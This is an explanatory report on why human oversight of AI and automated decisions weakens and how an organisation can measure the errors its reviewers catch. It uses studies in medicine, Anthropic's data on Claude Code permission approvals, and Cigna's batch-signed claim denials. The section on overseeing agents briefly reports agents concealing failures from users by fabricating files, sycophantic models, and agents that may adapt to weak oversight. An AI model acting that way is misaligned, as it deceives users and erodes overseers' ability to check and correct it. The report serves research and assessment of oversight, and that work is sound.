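| Automation bias | A ready-made answer reduces the effort people put into finding other evidence | Reviewers do worse on cases the system gets wrong than they would do without it |
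| Declining vigilance | Errors are so rare that reviewers stop expecting them | Reviewers miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer |
| Approval fatigue | Reviewers receive many requests to approve mostly harmless actions | Reviewers reject fewer dangerous requests as the number of earlier requests grows |
| Loss of skill | Reviewers stop practising the task | Their performance without the system falls |
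| Loss of awareness | Reviewers watch results instead of doing the work | They cannot say what the system has done or will do next, and they take over slowly |

The mechanisms can operate together. A tired caseworker who has forgotten how to calculate an entitlement will probably also rely on the proposed figure. The mechanisms should still be considered separately, because a rest break might relieve fatigue but will not restore a lost skill.

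### Automation bias

*Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information. It also cites older research in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

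*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating supposedly from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

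These falls overstate the harm, because part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. The researchers also invented the suggestions, made far more of them wrong than a working product would, and used readings that had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists, but it cannot predict how many cancers a clinic would miss.

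In a smaller experiment, ten readers from Britain's breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers apparently treated the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing was there, which matters for any system that sends reviewers only the cases it flags as suspicious. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal because the study was small and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

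More recent studies test large language models. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a model's suggestions as they wished. One group received unaltered suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious, deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked unaided. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

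Automation may not be the main cause of reviewers' deference. When researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount. Reviewers at an agency might therefore defer to a senior colleague's proposals about as much as they do to the software's.

### When reviewers disagree and still fail

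Reviewers also reject good advice, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. It was prominent in a European Commission experiment on hiring and lending, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, each of whom chose between two applicants 12 times. They assigned each participant to work alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

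The applicants were 528 members of the public. Each had spent five minutes adding up numbers, which stood for job performance, and had played a game in which they decided how much money to return to a lender, which stood for loan repayment. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well. They saw how the AI had graded each characteristic, and the researchers warned them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

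Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They slightly favoured women without AI, did not favour them with the fair AI, and discriminated against them with the generic AI. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when its overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The AI's prejudice still affected the professionals' decisions, so frequent disagreement with an AI does not prove that a review works.

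In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for the task it tested, but adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, and the fieldwork dates from summer 2023. Twelve quick choices also reveal little about how reliance develops with daily use of the same system.

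### Rare errors

A reviewer who wants to find errors will still miss a larger share of them when they are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this with volunteers who looked for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. At that last rate, they gave up searching sooner, often in less time than it usually took to find a tool.

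In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) disputed this explanation. They found that in many misses, people had noticed the target but had already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. Participants who could correct their last answer caught many of these mistakes. If such mistakes were the whole explanation, an undo button would solve much of the problem.

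Evidence from a hospital suggests that even professionals with time to think miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a breast screening service over nine months. Radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The readers in that session knew they were taking part in a study, which may have sharpened their attention.

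Harmful errors make up 1% of proposals at the benefits agency, the same share as in Wolfe's hardest condition. Reading a claim differs from searching a picture, so his figures can only illustrate the effect. If the caseworkers missed 30% of harmful errors, 300 a year would get through, three times the agency's limit.

Suppose that an older version of the software had made harmful errors in 10% of claims, and that caseworkers had missed 16% of them.

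| Software | Harmful errors a year | Share missed | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 10,000 | 16% | 1,600 |
| Current version, if the miss rate had stayed the same | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| Current version, with the higher miss rate | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Current version, with no review | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

On these figures, claimants are much better off with the new software, even though the caseworkers have become less vigilant. Claimants would be better off even with no review at all. The danger is that an agency will plan on the catch rate it measured under the old software. It would then expect 160 uncaught errors and get almost twice as many.

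### Approval fatigue

Reviewers become less vigilant because errors are rare, so even someone who receives only two requests a day may lose vigilance without ever becoming fatigued. Fatigue grows with the number of requests. An AI agent that asks permission for each step can cause both problems, because it may interrupt its user dozens of times in an afternoon, nearly always for something harmless.

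The largest test so far comes from Anthropic, an AI company whose coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

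Ordinary users approve 97% of such requests. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone is little evidence of weak review, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may scrutinize plans more because plans come up less often and can be judged against what the user wanted. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

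Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers were also working on somebody else's project, and developers whose own files were at risk might have looked harder. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline over a session, because people who click quickly may have answered more of the late requests. But even the early rate of 17% is poor, and fatigue can hardly explain it, so many testers were not reading the requests closely to begin with.

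This may not apply to the benefits agency, because a three-minute review is a different task from approving a command in a second or two. Still, a caseworker doing three-minute reviews without a break would finish the fiftieth after two and a half hours.

### Loss of skill

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, the software raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Researchers then studied how doctors who had used the software performed without it.

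In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. As Sánchez recounts, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

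Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so differences in the patients or the season might have affected the result. Doctors may also have kept their skill but changed their habits, for example by searching less thoroughly once they were used to the AI pointing things out. Lost skill and changed habits would both harm patients when the AI was unavailable, but habits should be easier to reverse.

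A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had removed it. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, including an adenoma.)

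| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group performed significantly worse after losing AI than before gaining it. Six of the 13 endoscopists found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five found them more often, and two found them about as often.

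Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline might therefore last only as long as doctors use AI regularly. If so, an organisation that plans to keep using AI would still face the problem, because its reviewers would remain in the same position as the Polish doctors.

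The Norwegian result is also compatible with a real loss. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower than before AI to 12% higher. Some inexperienced endoscopists did few examinations in the last phase, and the trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are among those AI helps doctors find. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, found no decline in unaided detection over three years. But doctors also gain experience in three years, which could hide a loss.

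None of these studies covers people who learned the job with AI from the start. A caseworker hired at the benefits agency next year may never calculate an entitlement by hand, so researchers would have no record of her unaided work to compare with her work using the software.

### Loss of awareness

A person can keep all their skills and still be unable to help because they do not know what is going on. Researchers call this knowledge *situation awareness*, which means noticing the important facts, understanding them, and anticipating what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects situation awareness. Participants planned routes with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation were less aware of the situation and took longer to make decisions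 on their own. These effects were smaller for participants who had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that participants had gone from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how little time a person may have to understand a situation after automation disconnects. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors above the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling. They also found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, so their lack of skill and lack of awareness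 probably made each other worse.

In office work, where nobody has to take over the controls, it may be harder to notice that a reviewer has lost track of how the system is performing. Each caseworker at the benefits agency sees one claim at a time, so if the software began to misread one employer's payslips, each might see only a single odd refusal and miss the pattern. Something similar happened with a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the tool before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes an outside study of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who received the alerts one patient at a time could not have calculated either figure.

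### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

AI agents combine the five mechanisms. An agent may take a hundred steps while its user does something else, then ask the user to approve the next one. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. Two of the three work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the third works at the research institute Data & Society.

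Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent properly requires a user to pursue their original goal while also following the agent's plan, the tools it selects, the instructions it gives those tools and the results. All this arrives faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts. In one study the researchers cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over time, people who work this way lose both the skill and the awareness needed to intervene.

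The paper's most original claim is that approvals from tired users could affect training in ways that weaken oversight further. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they judge agents partly by whether users accept the results. A tired user might accept a vague plan that an alert one would reject. If developers count both responses as equally good evidence, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and leave out awkward details. Such output would be easier to approve and harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop, and evidence supports only some of its steps.

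| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents produce more material than users can follow | Users and developers report it, but nobody has established where the limit lies |
| Users approve dangerous actions | Shown in Anthropic's test, with paid testers |
| Long use weakens skill and awareness | Mixed in colonoscopy; for users of agents, mostly their own reports |
| Developers train on careless approvals | Plausible, because training on human feedback is common; the extent is unknown |
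| Training then makes agents harder to oversee | Conjecture |

The last step has indirect support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted *sycophantic* models, which agree with users more than other people would. A developer who trained a model to win approval might therefore unintentionally get a flattering one. Mitchell and colleagues also cite tests in which agents concealed failures from their users, for instance by fabricating files. Neither finding involves a tired overseer, and nobody has followed an agent through a cycle of careless approval and retraining to see whether it becomes harder to check.

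Developers increasingly use feedback from AI systems in place of human ratings, as the paper notes, and this could also interrupt the loop. Mitchell and colleagues regard the trend as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will correct agents' behaviour. But if human approvals matter less in training, careless ones also do less damage there. The early steps of the loop are enough to justify concern, and an organisation can act on them without waiting for evidence about the later ones.

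Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned when to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The difference between the tools is real, but to show that people are already struggling, they rely largely on users' own accounts and on initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between regions of the brain. Writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent, and records of what users actually do are a better test.

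### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, provides such records. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

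Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which puts them on the loop rather than in it. If they were just paying less attention, both approvals and interruptions would probably decline.

This is a fair point against the bleakest reading of Mitchell and colleagues, but an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. When Anthropic classified the reasons for interrupting, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% occurred because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users who have stopped approving steps in advance can object only by interrupting, so they would probably interrupt more even if they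 were watching less closely than before. Users who reach 750 sessions are also a self-selected group, because they liked the product enough to keep using it.

Harder tasks seem to get less supervision. In a separate sample from customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on more complex tasks. Most of the actions carried little risk, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see reviews that happened elsewhere in a customer's business.

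In its February publication, the company took users' behaviour as a sign of active monitoring, but in its August publication it described users as clicking through requests by habit. Both could be accurate, since users may pay little attention to the fortieth request to run a command and still notice when a project is heading in the wrong direction. But a dangerous command may take effect in less than a second, and interrupting it after that is too late.

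### Years of use

Most of this evidence covers hours or months. The physicians in the language model trial worked through six cases, and the Commission's professionals made 12 choices. Budzyń and colleagues observed three months of AI use. Anthropic's February data cover late 2025 and early 2026, when the product was changing and gaining users so quickly that newer and longer-standing users may have been different kinds of people. The longest studies were in colonoscopy. The Norwegian trial ran for more than three and a half years and the Japanese study for three, and neither found a significant decline.

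None of the experiments studied caseworkers who review benefits decisions, so there is no sound way to convert the figures from mammography or coding into a catch rate for the agency. Adding the five effects together would count some missed errors twice, since a reviewer who is both tired and out of practice still misses a false figure only once. Researchers also know little about how much practice it takes to restore a skill, or whether a week away from approval requests restores attention.

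The gaps in the evidence are no reason for confidence. Sánchez points out that researchers usually design trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm, so the weak evidence of harm may partly reflect the design of the trials. Bainbridge's concern about successors who never did the work by hand has been tested even less, because a proper test would take a generation of staff. It would also have to compare those successors with people who still decide cases without AI, and an agency that moves all its caseworkers to the software at once will have no such people left.

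## Measuring how much oversight a decision actually gets

The benefits agency has to measure its own catch rate, because no published study can supply it. Before that, an assessor can learn a lot from records the agency already keeps, which are sometimes enough to show that a review provides no real oversight.

### Tracing one decision

The assessor traces one finished decision from the first piece of data to its effect on a person, noting at each step what software did and what a person could see. The assessor marks the steps where software filters, ranks or sets a default. A filter removes material before anyone sees it, a ranking determines which cases people reach before they tire, and a default takes effect unless somebody objects.

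Suppose the assessor traces a refused claim for rent money. The claimant uploaded three payslips, and the software set one aside because the scan was blurred (a filter). It put the claim near the end of the day's queue because it rated the claim as simple (a ranking). It then filled in "refuse" (a default), and the caseworker accepted it. She may have checked everything on her screen, but the blurred payslip was not on it. Checking only what the filter lets through does not oversee the filter, so somebody has to separately check a sample of what it removed.

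In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica used internal documents and interviews with former staff to describe how Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, reviewed claims. Cigna had listed tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justified each one. When a bill arrived, software compared its codes with the list. Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, then signed the resulting denials in batches. The company calls this process PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis.

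The medical judgement in this process went into writing the list. According to the former staff, medical directors saw no patient records when they signed a batch, so they could not notice that the list was wrong for a particular patient. One denied claim was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

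### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total, according to documents ProPublica obtained. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deal with 50 claims. By comparison, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization, a decision made before treatment on whether to cover it, according to a later ProPublica report reposted by the campaign group PNHP.

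Cigna first told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". In a fuller reply that July, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx is simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The company said it uses PxDx only for about 50 low-cost procedures and only after treatment, so the software never stops a patient from receiving care. It also said that the software pays the vast majority of these claims automatically, that PxDx denials are less than 1% of all the company's claims, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial.

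Even if all of this is true, the doctors' review could still have added nothing. Cigna defended the matching rule and played down the harm from a denial, but it did not explain what a doctor can contribute in 1.2 seconds. If the rule is reliable enough to need no doctor, the process is really automatic denial with a right of appeal. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so it would have been awkward for Cigna to describe the process that way. We also can't tell from the review time how many of the denials were wrong, and nobody has published that number.

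In July 2023, patients in California sued Cigna, whose health plans had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025 a judge held that Cigna could not read this promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty proceed. A ruling at this stage tests only whether a claim is plausible, as Courthouse News explains. In its later answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted that it has used the process to determine medical necessity.

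The ruling also shows why a trace has to start from internal records. The judge found that three of the six plaintiffs had no standing to challenge PxDx because it had not handled their claims. Cigna presented evidence that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that it had no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that the company often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of their own.

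The case is still undecided. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Both sides proposed that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

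### What review records can show

After the trace, the assessor compares the degree of autonomy the organisation claims with what its people do. The benefits agency says its caseworkers are in the loop for every claim. The assessor can test this by checking the agency's records for how long reviews take, how often reviewers edit or reverse a proposal, and which documents they open.

Short review times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can read a file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer may leave one open for ten minutes while making coffee. The assessor also needs the full spread of times, because averages can mislead. Caseworkers at the agency would average three minutes per claim if they spent one minute on each of 350 claims and 17 minutes on each of the other 50.

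The record of which documents reviewers opened can give an upper limit on the share of errors they catch. If the software misreads a payslip and its summary repeats the mistake, a caseworker can find the error only by opening the payslip. Caseworkers who open payslips in 5% of claims, without knowing which claims are risky, will catch about 5% of these errors at best. Edits need to be sorted by what they change, because correcting a spelling mistake in a letter is not evidence that the reviewer checked the decision.

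Mitchell and colleagues list several warning signs for people who oversee AI agents. Each of them could also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Attention is declining | Reviewers have become quicker with practice |
| Reviews take no longer when the agent's work is more complex | Reviewers are not analysing the harder work | A better display has made complex work easier to check |
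| Reviewers disagree less over time, or as the work gets harder | Reviewers are giving in | The agent has improved |
| Reviewers do not ask for more information when the stakes rise | Reviewing has stopped | The screen already shows the evidence |
| The agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | The agent is adapting to weak oversight, or encouraging it | The developer changed the output style for everyone |

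The researchers proposed the last two signs themselves and report no test of either. They also recommend audits, in which someone re-examines past decisions and compares an agent's summary of its work with the raw record of its actions.

They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff performance. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target. Caseworkers who must spend at least three minutes on a case will learn to leave its window open for that long. Cigna also measured its reviewers closely, but the monthly scorecard it sent them showed how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

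### Why a low reversal rate is ambiguous

The number of reversals is easy to obtain but can be misread, because the share of all proposals that reviewers correctly reverse is the error rate multiplied by the catch rate, or *p* × *d*. Suppose caseworkers corrected 300 harmful errors last year, or 0.3% of claims. If the agency did not already know its error rate, several combinations of error rate and catch rate would fit that figure.

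| Error rate (*p*) | Catch rate (*d*) | Errors corrected | Errors that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 100% | 300 | 0 |
| 1% | 30% | 300 | 700 |
| 3% | 10% | 300 | 2,700 |

The first row describes excellent software with perfect reviewers, and the last describes poor software with reviewers who miss almost everything. A manager who sees only the 300 corrections cannot tell which case applies. A drop in corrections is just as ambiguous, because either *p* or *d* may have fallen.

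Appeals do not resolve the ambiguity, because most people never appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Successful appeals therefore reveal some errors but not the total number.

A more reliable method is to have experts decide a random sample of claims again from the original documents, without seeing the earlier result. This measures the error rate directly, but measuring the catch rate this way is slow. If 1% of claims have harmful errors, the experts would have to review about 20,000 claims to find 200 errors, which would take 4,000 hours at 12 minutes a claim.

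### Seeded errors

The agency can get its 200 errors much faster by adding *seeded errors* to the review queue. These are known mistakes that the agency uses to test whether reviewers find them, and blocks from taking effect. Anthropic's test of coding users used seeded errors, and so did the study that slipped mammograms showing cancer into a clinic's normal workload.

To run the test, the agency copies closed claims for which experts have established the right decision, so that no real claimant has to wait. It seeds the copies with errors like those its software makes, such as reading a monthly wage as a weekly one, and mixes them into the ordinary queue. Caseworkers know that the agency runs such tests but cannot tell which claims are tests. A seeded error counts as found only if the caseworker corrects it or stops the decision. Before the test begins, the agency should check that the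 block keeping test decisions from taking effect works, because NORAD's false alarm in 1979 started with test data in a live system.

Suppose that caseworkers find 60 of 200 seeded errors, a catch rate of 30%. A different 200 errors would have produced a slightly different rate. The standard error is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200, or about 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 24% to 36%. If seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones, caseworkers miss between about 640 and 760 of the year's 1,000 harmful errors. The agency needs a catch rate of 90%, which is too far above the interval for chance to explain the shortfall.

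Smaller tests are much less precise. If caseworkers found six of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate would again be 30%, but the interval would run from roughly 10% to 50%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many seeded errors.

### How a seeded test can mislead

The interval accounts only for chance, and an unrealistic mix of seeded errors can distort the result by more. Suppose half of the 200 seeded errors were visible on the caseworker's screen, such as a total that did not add up, and the other half could be found only by opening the payslip. Caseworkers found 55 of the visible errors and five of the hidden ones. If hidden errors make up 80% of the software's real mistakes, the catch rate in real work is about 15%, half the 30% measured in the test. The agency should therefore match the proportions of each type of seeded error to those that expert re-checking finds among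 real errors, and report results for each type.

Seeded errors can also be too easy to recognise. Caseworkers may learn to spot test claims by their old dates or oddly round figures instead of finding the errors, which inflates the catch rate. If the seeded errors are so subtle that experts disagree about them, the catch rate will understate how well caseworkers catch real errors.

The frequency of seeded errors matters because people miss more errors when errors are rare. The agency handles 2,000 claims a week, about 20 of them with harmful errors. Adding all 200 seeded errors in one week would raise the share of errors from 1% to 10%, a change that nearly halved the share of targets missed in the tool-search experiment. A one-week test could therefore overestimate how many errors caseworkers normally catch. Spreading the seeded errors over a year would keep the share near 1.2%, but the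 agency would wait a year for the results. Adding four a day for ten weeks is a reasonable compromise, although it would still double the share of errors.

The agency should also decide in advance what happens when someone misses a seeded error. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. If a miss leads to a disciplinary meeting instead, caseworkers have good reason to object to anything that looks slightly unusual.

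### Ability and willingness to object

A caseworker who rejected every proposal would catch every error, so a catch rate needs to be reported alongside the share of correct proposals that reviewers wrongly reject. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. It uses both rates to separate a reviewer's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell wrong proposals from right ones, from their *criterion*, how suspicious they have to be before objecting.

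To calculate sensitivity, the assessor converts the catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate into positions on a bell curve, called z-scores, and subtracts the second from the first. For a catch rate of 30% and a wrongful rejection rate of 1%, the z-scores are −0.52 and −2.33, so sensitivity is 1.8. The textbook symbol for sensitivity is *d′*, which is unrelated to the catch rate *d*. A score of zero means that the person cannot tell right proposals from wrong ones. The table compares four imaginary caseworkers. Its last column shows how many of the year's 99,000 other proposals the agency would wrongly reject if every caseworker performed like that one.

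| Caseworker | Errors caught | Correct proposals rejected | Sensitivity | Wrongful rejections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 1% | 1.8 | 990 |
| Ben | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 5,940 |
| Chloe | 60% | 1% | 2.6 | 990 |
| Dev | 30% | 30% | 0 | 29,700 |

Ben catches twice as many errors as Ana, but only because he objects more readily. He is no better at recognising errors, and his colleagues have to deal with thousands of needless rejections. Chloe is better at recognising errors. Dev has the same catch rate as Ana, but his judgments are no better than rejecting claims at random.

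The remedy depends on which quality is lacking. If the agency stopped requiring a written justification for each rejection, someone like Ana would probably become more like Ben. Making her more like Chloe would take better evidence, more time or more training. A caseworker who never opens the payslip has a sensitivity of zero for errors that can't be seen without it, however willing she is to object.

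The agency can estimate wrongful rejections by having an expert check the proposals that caseworkers rejected in ordinary work, so it doesn't need to plant test claims for this. Sensitivity scores are still approximate, because the calculation assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of the same width for right and wrong proposals, which may not be true of paperwork. A score based on one person's few test claims will also be unreliable.

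### Evidence for a claim of human approval

Banks may soon have a standard list of such evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a financial firm publish a testable claim about each AI agent it uses, covering how autonomous the agent is, where it works, what it may do and what controls contain it. Hsu is a former head of the US national bank regulator. The proposal is a September 2026 working draft linked to MLCommons, a non-profit that would sponsor the scheme.

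The draft sorts agents into tiers of autonomy. In tier T2, a person approves every material action and sees the specific resource it will affect. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. In T4, the agent acts without real-time approval, and software blocks anything outside its limits.

To claim T2, a firm needs more than an approval button in its software. Hsu and colleagues ask how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject what the agent proposes. They also want evidence that reviewers see the resource affected and the consequences of the action, a quality check on a sample of reviews, and "habituation testing", which is another name for seeded-error testing. If the logs show that people consistently approve by reflex, the firm has to classify the agent as T3, whatever its settings are.

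This evidence has to come from the firm's real approval logs, even when an independent assessor does the rest of the testing, because a laboratory trial cannot show how people approve decisions in their ordinary work. The firm controls those logs, so an assessor should ask for the raw records as well as the firm's summary.

Moving an agent from T2 to T3 is more accurate, but may still overstate the oversight it gets. A T3 agent is supposed to recognise when it needs help, and the firm has to test how quickly a person can take over. An agent designed to have every action approved may have no way to ask for help. If its reviewers approve by reflex, it has no working human check, and it may also lack the software limits that T4 requires.

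The benefits agency could supply most of this evidence and still not know whether its oversight was sufficient. Caseworkers who find 30% of seeded errors are not approving purely by reflex, but Hsu and colleagues' account of human approval doesn't include a minimum catch rate for firms, so the agency has to set that threshold itself.

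## Setting the integrity requirement from consequence and supervision

A minimum catch rate is not enough by itself, because the number of errors reviewers miss also depends on how many the software makes. The agency has to set the catch rate and a limit on the software's errors together, starting from the number of harmful errors it will tolerate.

### The core relation

Call the number of decisions in a year *N*. Software with an error rate of *p* makes *N* × *p* harmful errors. Reviewers catch a share *d* of them, and the remaining share, 1 − *d*, takes effect:

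uncaught harmful errors = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

If an organisation tolerates at most *H* of these a year, rearranging the equation gives the highest error rate it can permit:

highest permitted *p* = *H* ÷ (*N* × (1 − *d*))

At the benefits agency, *N* is 100,000 and *H* is 100.

| Catch rate (*d*) | Highest permitted error rate | If the agency then removes review, the software must be |
|---|---|---|
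| 90% | 1 in 100 | 10 times as reliable |
| 60% | 1 in 400 | 2.5 times as reliable |
| 30% | 1 in 700 | 1.4 times as reliable |
| 15% | 1 in 850 | 1.2 times as reliable |
| 0% (no review) | 1 in 1,000 | No change |

Removing reviewers who catch 90% of errors makes the integrity requirement ten times stricter. Removing reviewers who catch 30% changes it much less, because 70% of the errors were already getting through. Ottenheimer and Schneier's claim that systems need more integrity when they have less oversight therefore holds strongly where the review was good. A system with poor review was already almost unsupervised, so the strict requirement applied before the reviewers were removed.

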